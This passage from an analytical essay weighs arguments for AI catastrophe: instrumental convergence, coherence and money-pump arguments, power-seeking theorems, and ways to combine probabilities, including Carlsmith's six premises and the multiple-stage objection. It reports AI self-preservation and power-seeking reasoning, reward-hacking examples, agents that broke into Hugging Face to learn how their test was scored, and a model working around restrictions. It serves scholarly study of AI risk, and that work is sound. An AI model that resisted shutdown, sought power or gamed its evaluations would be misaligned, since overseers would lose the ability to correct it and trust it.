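The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant system might want only to calculate the digits of pi. He then argues for instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

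1. A system has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. It can do more for that goal if it is still running, so it has reason to avoid being shut down.
3. It will do more for that goal if it still has it later, so it has reason to stop people changing it.
4. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so it has reason to gather them.
5. An intelligent system will notice these reasons and act on them.
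6. People can shut it down, change its goals and withhold resources, so in many situations it has reason to take power away from them.

A system could seek survival and power without fearing death or enjoying power. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. He points out that people do not normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

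Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might leave resources alone if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or if rivals already hold them. But even a system with a modest goal could seek more and more resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This matters in the paperclip case because the hundredth check barely raises the chance of success.

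*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss 2025, with Helena Ward and Jen Semler) disputes the third step. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because an agent that foresees the change still has the old goal and can see that the change would set that goal back.

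### The money pump

All this assumes that an advanced system will act like an agent with settled goals. Decision theorists usually model such an agent as maximising expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each number by how likely the outcome is, and picks the option with the highest total. Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will fit this model because an agent that does not fit it can be led into a sure loss. This is called a coherence argument.

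*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the loss with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. They would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because the title is better and the pay only slightly worse. For the same reason, they would rather be a full professor at $5,000 than an associate professor. These preferences form a cycle, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap.

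| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, $5,000 | Assistant professorship, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship, $6,000 | Associate professorship, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professorship, $5,500 | Full professorship, $5,000 | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

Someone who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this by stopping after the first swap, but Gustafsson has a version that works even then. Suppose the dean offers first to confirm the full professorship for $20, then the associate post, then the assistant post. Accepting any offer ends the matter, and refusing all three leaves the academic with the full professorship for nothing. The academic knows that they would accept the last offer, since they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. The second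 offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. The first offer is then a choice between the associate post and a full professorship less $20. They prefer the full professorship, so they pay $20 to keep a job they already had.

This is a good argument against circular preferences, but an agent can avoid them without maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility model only if they meet four conditions. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must meet all four conditions to avoid a sure loss, and that completeness is the weak point.

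Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it is exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A gap seems to expose the agent to another money pump. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers to trade it the album for both, and then offers it the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album refuses the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against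 its preferences. Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has no inconsistencies among the preferences it does have.

Gustafsson rejects this solution because he holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, so the lost dollar is a sunk cost the agent should ignore. He uses that principle to construct a more elaborate pump that forces a loss on any agent with gaps. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether remembering past refusals is rational, but the question about AI is what systems will do. A system that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing by having gaps, so pressure to avoid losses would not remove them. This could matter for safety, because a system with a gap between continuing to run and being switched off might have no reason to use any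 resources to prevent shutdown.

A critic in the comments under Thornley's essay pointed out that one can prove a theorem against circular preferences, and thought that people had already noticed the problem with completeness. But the two agreed on the main point, that coherence arguments alone cannot make the case for AI risk, because someone also has to show that the systems will pursue goals. The critic thought there were plausible arguments of a different kind for that.

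Avoiding losses may also matter less than the argument requires. Bostrom observes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. And the expected-utility model rules out very little behaviour. A system that shuts down whenever someone asks can be described as maximising a utility function that gives the highest value to shutting down when asked. Predicting that a system will seek power therefore requires knowing something about what it values.

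### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show that most things a system could value lead to the same behaviour. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of a learning agent with a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible.

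"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each possible future has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with only one possible future can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two futures will take the better one, which has an average reward of 2/3. With *n* futures the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a state with more options has more power.

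The proof works by shuffling rewards. Suppose a system can be shut down or can settle permanently in any of three other states, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other three-quarters. The same is true of any four different rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, the optimal policy avoids shutdown under at least half of all shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a similar small example. The share could be far higher when a system can reach many more states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

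The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, so rewards over any finite period do not count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues also say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense, as Pac-Man does just by staying away from ghosts, would take power from others.

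### Random desires

Turner's agents care only about which states they reach. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, allows that a real agent may also care about what it does to get there. A system that values calculating pi for its own sake, for example, might not want to stop to seize more computers.

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent system has desires, and that without careful design those desires are like a random draw from all possible ones. He shows that in a single decision between two options, such a system is equally likely to prefer either. He does find three biases when there are more than two options or a series of decisions. The system is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later.

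The last two can be quite strong in simple cases. Suppose the system sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will pass up the first. Or suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose freely between two outcomes, or change them and be sure of getting the first. It is comparing the better of two outcomes with a single one, and if all three values are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

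But favoring paths with more choices can put a system's survival at risk. In another of Gallow's examples, the system can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A system with random desires will often prefer the roulette because that path has more choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

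He concludes that the biases give some reason for worry but do not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent system. A defender of Bostrom could reply that developers do not pick a system's desires at random but train it to finish long and difficult tasks, which may favour the kind of lasting goals Bostrom's argument starts from.

Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he will not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Bostrom also expects such obstacles to shrink for a superintelligence with mature technology. With one launch, for example, it could send out a self-copying spacecraft to begin collecting the resources of other star systems, so even a slight desire for more resources would justify the launch. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone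 who says that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a system is already assuming something about its desires. This is true of drawbacks such as lost time or a guilty conscience, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, because a better chance of success makes a plan more attractive to any agent that wants the result.

### How much power

A system could seek some power without seeking enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

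- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last supports the prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that nobody has established it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy every rival, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of its rivals' people.

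The incidents of 2026 fit the second claim better than the third. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently sought access as a means of learning how their test was scored, and there is no sign that they wanted control over people.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems ignore the people who build AI. He argued that if most ways of shuffling a reward function are dangerous, designers should not choose one at random. He also objected that the models describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. Turner and colleagues had anticipated the first objection. They agree that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

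There is some evidence that this is hard. Thorstad himself describes a system that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He replies that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He tested this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When he proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds.

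The refusal shows that a language model can state the right objection, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task in which heeding the objection would keep it from getting a high score. Claude worked around restrictions in most of the cases that Anthropic reported. None of those cases came close to a catastrophe, however, and Thorstad is right that no one has shown that misdirected goals become extreme enough to cause one as systems improve.

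Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because one cannot always rank the agent's options by power.

### What preferences models have

Gallow ends his paper by calling for careful empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have. The theorems derive what follows from a given set of preferences, so they cannot show whether training produces such preferences.

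In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, and checked how well a single utility function fit the answers. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1 per cent. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of such triples.

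This suggests that language models become harder to money-pump as they grow, as a coherence argument would predict. But the models had to pick one outcome each time, even if they had no preference between, say, the egg and the album, so the test could easily miss preferential gaps. To find a gap, researchers would have to add the equivalent of Thornley's dollar to one side and see whether the answer changed. The models were also stating preferences about imaginary outcomes, and they might act differently on real tasks. Consistency also doesn't show what a model prefers, since a model could consistently prefer being switched off to gaining power.

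### The verdict on power-seeking

Most people in this debate could accept that a system has reason to gain power and resist correction if it has goals that reach far into the future, gives little weight to people's control over their own lives, and has a good chance of succeeding. They disagree about how many possible systems meet these conditions, and even more about how many real systems will.

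Decision theory is well equipped to check proofs, and it has found errors. Thornley, for example, showed that a widely repeated claim about coherence was false as people usually stated it. But the field gets much less feedback on whether its ideal agents resemble trained systems. The group working on the question is small, and its members often help with one another's papers, so their views are not fully independent. Gallow, for instance, thanks Thornley, Sharadin and one of Cappelen's co-authors for their comments.

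A reader who wants a probability for this part of the five-part argument may be tempted to take one from the theorems. But the three-quarters in the shutdown example is a share of the ways to shuffle four rewards, and it would be the chance that a real system avoids shutdown only if developers picked a shuffle at random. For a real system, the calculation would look more like this:

P(seeks power) = P(dangerous goals) × P(seeks power if it has them) + P(other goals) × P(seeks power if it has those)

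Decision theorists can say something about how likely a system is to seek power, given its goals. How likely it is to have those goals depends on training, and machine learning researchers cannot yet measure that. If a system with dangerous goals would seek power nine times in ten and any other system never would, the overall probability of power-seeking is 0.9 per cent when training produces dangerous goals one time in a hundred, and 45 per cent when it does so half the time. The nine-in-ten figure also depends on the barriers in place, because the same system might try to take power if they were weak but not if they were strong.

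## How far probabilities for the parts fix the probability of the whole

Suppose that each of the five fields gave a definite probability for its claim in the five-part argument. Someone practising piecewise deference would then want the probability that all five claims are true, but the rules of probability usually determine only a range for it. The range is narrow if all five probabilities are close to 1 or at least one is close to 0.

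### The limits on a conjunction

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and each of the five claims is true in 80 of them, so each has a probability of 0.8. If all five are false in the same 20 futures, the whole argument holds in the other 80. But if no two are false in the same future, then every future has one false claim, and the argument holds in none. Every field could therefore be right that its own claim is likely even though the whole argument is certain to fail.

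The same reasoning gives limits for any number of claims. A conjunction (several claims all being true) cannot be more probable than the least probable claim in it. It fails if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that is no more than the separate chances of failure added together. For *n* claims with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, those chances add up to *n* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower limit:

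*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ the smallest of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

| Probability of each of five claims | Lowest possible for all five | If the claims are independent | Highest possible for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

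Multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that each is equally likely whether or not the others are true. No field has shown that they are. METR's view that Anthropic's models were safe mainly because they were weak suggests that capability and danger are not independent.

If all five fields gave their claims a probability of 0.9, the whole argument would be at least as likely as not, but if they all gave 0.8, its probability could be as low as 0. The range is even wider when one field gives no number. If the other four gave 0.99, the probability of the whole could be anything from 0 to 0.99. The claim about power-seeking aims is close to this case, because researchers say their tools are not good enough to reach a verdict.

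An exact answer requires conditional probabilities. With a vertical bar for "given", the calculation begins:

P(all five) = P(capability) × P(aims | capability) × P(failed containment | capability and aims) × …

Machine learning researchers can estimate the probability of capability on its own. The other four factors are answers to connecting questions, which are about how one field's answer affects another's. So if each of the five fields considers only its own claim, together they supply only one of the five numbers the calculation needs.

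### When one denial is enough

A low probability for one necessary claim limits the probability of the whole argument much more than a high one does. If computer security researchers put the probability of failed containment at 0.05, the probability of the whole argument could not exceed 0.05, even if the other four claims were certain and however the claims were related. A single field can therefore show that the argument is improbable by firmly rejecting a necessary claim, but it cannot establish the argument alone.

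The denial must address the claim as the argument uses it. Security researchers might say that ordinary precautions nearly always contain ordinary software, but that doesn't show that the precautions are unlikely to fail against a highly capable system that is trying to get out.

A veto is also only as strong as the reader's trust in the field. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the field's finding does not apply to advanced AI, and would put the claim at 0.5 if so. The limit then rises from 0.05 to

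0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

If the field's estimate were one in a million, the same doubt would still leave the limit at about 0.05. Extreme estimates therefore add little unless the reader is almost sure that the field's scope conditions hold.

### Alternative routes

AI catastrophe could also happen without the five-part argument being true, for example if people gradually handed over control. When any of several routes would be enough, the limits are different:

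the largest of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ

The upper limit is 1 if the sum is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the five-part route has a probability of 0.10, a gradual handover 0.06, and a deliberate release that nobody can stop 0.03. The probability of catastrophe is then between 0.10 and 0.19. If decision theorists showed that AI systems would almost never seek power, and this cut the probability of the five-part route to zero, the probability of catastrophe would still be between 0.06 and 0.09.

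Denying a claim that every route depends on would have a larger effect. All three routes require AI systems capable enough for people to lose control to them permanently. If machine learning researchers put the probability of such systems at 0.05, the total could not exceed 0.05, however many routes depended on them. So a sceptic who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe altogether because one field denies a claim must first check whether the other routes also depend on that claim.

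### One fact behind several claims

Experts in different fields may all be uncertain about the same thing. Suppose that all five claims depend on one unsettled fact, such as whether AI systems can soon learn to do almost anything a person can. Each claim has a probability of 0.9 if they can and 0.1 if they can't. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely and that the claims are independent once the fact is known.

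Every field would then correctly report a probability of 0.5. Multiplying those verdicts gives 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But the true probability of all five claims is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

which is more than nine times higher. None of the fields has made a mistake. The mistake comes from multiplying averages that conceal the same uncertainty five times.

Using conditional probabilities corrects the error. If the capability claim is true, the chance that the unsettled fact is a yes rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of the second claim rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the second claim is also true, the chance of the third is about 0.89. The fourth and fifth each have a chance close to 0.90, given that all the claims before them are true. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 gives 0.30 again.

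A shared fact can also make the whole argument less likely. Perhaps obviously dangerous systems would frighten governments into acting and customers into staying away. Then whatever made the claims about capability, aims and containment more likely would make those about use and adjustment less likely. Suppose the shared fact is equally likely to hold or not. If it holds, the first three claims each have a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1, and if it doesn't, these figures are reversed. Each claim still averages 0.5, but the probability of all five falls to about 0.004. The same five verdicts are therefore compatible with a probability for the whole argument of 0.4 per cent or 30 per cent.

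### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to calculate the risk step by step. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it was that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

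He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, as the exact calculation requires. He did not assign the premises to disciplines, but his reasons for each probability suggest which disciplines a reader would have to consult.

| Premise | Probability, given those above it | Running total | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Machine learning |
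| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, machine learning |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Machine learning, decision theory, computer security |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Computer security, economics, history of technology |
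| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Computer security, history of technology, military strategy |
| That loss destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophy |

If the fifth premise is true, an AI catastrophe as defined here has already happened, so the closest figure for its probability is 5.4 per cent. The sixth premise is mostly about what makes a future good.

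Only the first premise belongs mainly to one field. The third, for instance, combines a technical question with a commercial one. Carlsmith expected it to be hard to make a system that would never seek power, because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure and do not directly control what the systems aim at. But a system is safe enough in practice if it does not seek power in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, watch it and train it against any power-seeking they observe. Tests should also reveal many faults before release. Even so, a company might use a risky system because it was very profitable or because competitors were using theirs. Neither a decision theorist nor an economist could estimate the 40 per cent from their own field alone, because it depends on both how well the training works and how companies behave.

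The damage premise also mixes fields. Carlsmith gave it a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. Whether people would respond to warnings is a question about institutions. The premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought this was still far from the loss of all human power, though a world that had let the damage reach that level would be in serious trouble.

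Carlsmith had little confidence in his final figure of 5 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also called the 5 per cent a lower bound, because a catastrophe might happen without fitting every premise, and thought he would add a percentage point or two for this. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

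Conditional estimates are fairly easy to update when a field learns something. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2021, and a reader who now considered the first premise certain could keep the other five numbers and get about 8 per cent. But the first premise covers any arrival date up to 2070. If the systems arrive early, researchers have less time to make them safe, so evidence of early arrival should probably also raise the 40 per cent on the third premise. A machine learning forecast that gave only the chance of arrival by 2070 would leave out how likely an early arrival is.

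### The multiple-stage objection

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people should not estimate an event's probability by listing many stages it has to pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them, which gives a small number. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

His main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which multiplied together came to about 2 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a single upset does not prove that 2 per cent was unreasonable. The gap between 25 and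 74 per cent is better evidence for his point, because each victory was also a reason to expect the next.

Yudkowsky identifies three faults. People don't condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages, and even those who know to do this fail to imagine how much their view would change if the earlier stages happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

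Avoiding high probabilities can greatly lower the overall estimate when there are many stages. If the right probability for each of six stages is 0.9 and a cautious person says 0.8, the product falls from 0.53 to 0.26. But caution can also raise an estimate. If the right probability for each stage is 0.1 and the person says 0.2, the product is 64 times too high. The objection suggests that Carlsmith's estimate is too low only if his conditional probabilities should have been higher, which is what people disagree about.

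Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's probabilities should have been much higher. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. Soares's own estimate was 77 per cent using a three-premise version of the argument and 69 per cent using all six premises, so adding stages lowered his estimate even though he was watching for the effect. That drop is small compared with the gap between 5 and 77 per cent, which Soares attributes largely to real disagreement about AI.

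Carlsmith had anticipated some of this by including the three-premise version in an appendix. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six premises. He also restated the argument as a list of ways for humanity to be safe, with a combined probability of 95 per cent. Soares replied that this had the same structure as the original argument, because any one of the listed ways was enough for survival. He suggested a test in which survival needs several things at once, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which were not his own estimates, the probability of survival is 22.5 per cent.

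Carlsmith's answer to this test was that humanity might survive without all three. That is also the best reply to the multiple-stage objection in general, because only some outcomes require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Nobody should raise that probability to avoid a fallacy. If one underlying fact connects the stages, he would make it a separate premise. In Silver's forecast, he would ask how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested that very rapid progress and general human incompetence might connect his premises. He also told Soares that he was thinking of revising the premise about permanent loss of power, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to a total loss of control than he had assumed.

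Yudkowsky's most severe criticism was of Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had used about 30 stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would succeed. Kaufman, who also discusses the objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had included only one route to success because he thought it far more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader answered that Kaufman had given the freezing and storage stages only about a 3 per cent chance of going well. The reader argued that if they did go well, cryonics had probably become large and successful, which would make nearly every later stage more likely too. Kaufman's method requires adjusting each stage's probability for the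 success of the earlier ones, and it is hard to believe that anyone could do this accurately for 30 stages.

The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, so using it is not a fallacy. The objection is that people estimate those probabilities badly, and it applies more strongly to piecewise deference than to Carlsmith, who at least tried to imagine the earlier premises being true before he judged the later ones. Economists and security specialists who answer separate surveys have no reason to do this unless somebody asks them to, and anyone who multiplied their answers would automatically commit the first fault Yudkowsky identified.

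### Experiments on splitting questions

Psychologists have tested how dividing a problem affects people's judgement. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven branches, including a flat battery, a faulty fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch.

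Others saw a diagram with three of the main branches missing. They should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned too few and so gave too much weight to the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, while adding detail within the branches made little difference.

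*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirmed that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not fully adjust for what was missing. It is less clear why they did not. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: that the missing causes do not come to mind, that people are unsure what "all other" includes, and that they trust the diagram to be complete.

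These results are about lists of alternatives, so they apply most directly to the routes to catastrophe. Someone who reads only about the five-part argument will probably underestimate the routes it leaves out, and someone who reads a list that divides misuse into six kinds may overestimate misuse. In both cases, whoever writes the list influences the answer, even if every expert is honest. This is a weakness in Lewis's proposal to draw one's own web of considerations and defer to experts only on the weights.

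In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied whether splitting a question makes the answer more accurate, using problems in which people estimate a quantity by multiplying its parts. For example, one could estimate how many cups of coffee a country drinks each year by multiplying its population, the share who drink coffee and the number of cups each drinker has in a year. In earlier published results, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. New experiments with 280 people and ten problems showed the same pattern.

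Splitting probably helps with the coffee estimate because people have a sense of how much one person drinks but not of billions of cups. A probability of catastrophe between 1 and 50 per cent is not extreme in that way, although one in a million would be. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* adds that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If someone overestimates all three coffee figures by 20 per cent, the answer is 73 per cent too high. People who are generally too optimistic or too gloomy about AI are likely to make such errors.

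*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds little evidence on whether multiplying the probabilities of stages gives better forecasts than estimating the outcome directly. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, split questions all the time. But they may have succeeded for other reasons, and they soon learned the outcomes of the events they forecast.

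Without better evidence, it is sensible to estimate the probability both ways and investigate any large difference. Short arguments need this check too. Cappelen and colleagues' argument has only two premises, so a person who gives each a probability of 50 per cent arrives at 25 per cent, but Carlsmith warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. The totals may also cover different periods. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, whereas Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the two-premise argument covers the next few thousand years.

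### Best guesses and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, people had seen no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many there should be. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and how long civilisations last. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor.

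Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine made-up factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the best guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range and repeated this many times, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time.

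The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of an empty galaxy differs because the nine unknown factors are the same for every star. If several of them happen to be low, life is rare everywhere, and even 100 billion stars may not produce a civilisation.

AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose they release 1,000 systems, each with a one in 1,000 chance of escaping for good. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that the systems share a containment method, which has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each system has a one in 100 chance of escaping, and otherwise none can escape. Each system's overall chance is still one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one escapes is only about 10 per cent. The shared unknown makes at least one escape less likely here,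 whereas an unknown shared by the claims in an argument can make it more likely that all of them are true.

If the uncertain factors are independent and the best guesses are averages, multiplying the guesses gives the correct probability of a single event. The Drake example therefore does not show that this method always overstates the risk of AI catastrophe. However, the product alone does not show how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose each of five conditional probabilities is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the others. The average product is about 3 per cent, but in 26 of the 32 combinations the product is about 2 per cent or less. The other six combinations, where it is 8 or 33 per cent, raise the average. A person who has to bet on the outcome should use 3 per cent. A government deciding whether to pay for research would also want to know that the danger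 is probably very small but might be ten times the average.

Sandberg and colleagues also tried something close to piecewise deference. They collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, picked one at random for every factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Most of the original papers had estimated more than 100 detectable civilisations in the galaxy, yet the recombined estimates gave about a 30 per cent chance that there was less than one. Combining the range of opinion on each factor thus led to a conclusion that few of the scientists' own totals suggested.

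Doing the same for AI, by combining a random economist's answer with a random security researcher's and so on, would treat opinions on different parts as unrelated. That may be reasonable for star formation and the origin of life, and Sandberg and colleagues found a modest effect when they checked two ways the Drake factors might be connected. It is less reasonable for AI, where capability affects nearly every other claim. In Field's survey of AI researchers, opinions on different statements also tended to fall into two clusters. Random mixing would produce many combinations of views that hardly anyone holds, and too few in which the answers are all gloomy or all reassuring.

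When Sandberg and colleagues replaced the published estimates with their own judgement of the uncertainty, the chance of fewer than one civilisation rose to 52 per cent. Nearly all of the change came from the origin of life, where they thought the plausible rates covered at least 200 powers of ten. With every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, the chance was still 41 per cent, so more precise measurements of star formation would hardly affect the answer.

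The five-part argument may be similarly uneven. Suppose the conditional probabilities for capability, containment, use and adjustment were all known to be 0.9, but the one for power-seeking aims could be anything from 0.01 to 0.9. The probability of the whole would be between 0.7 and 59 per cent, and economists could not narrow that range much by improving their estimate of how fast AI will spread.

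## When the fields' verdicts cannot all be accepted

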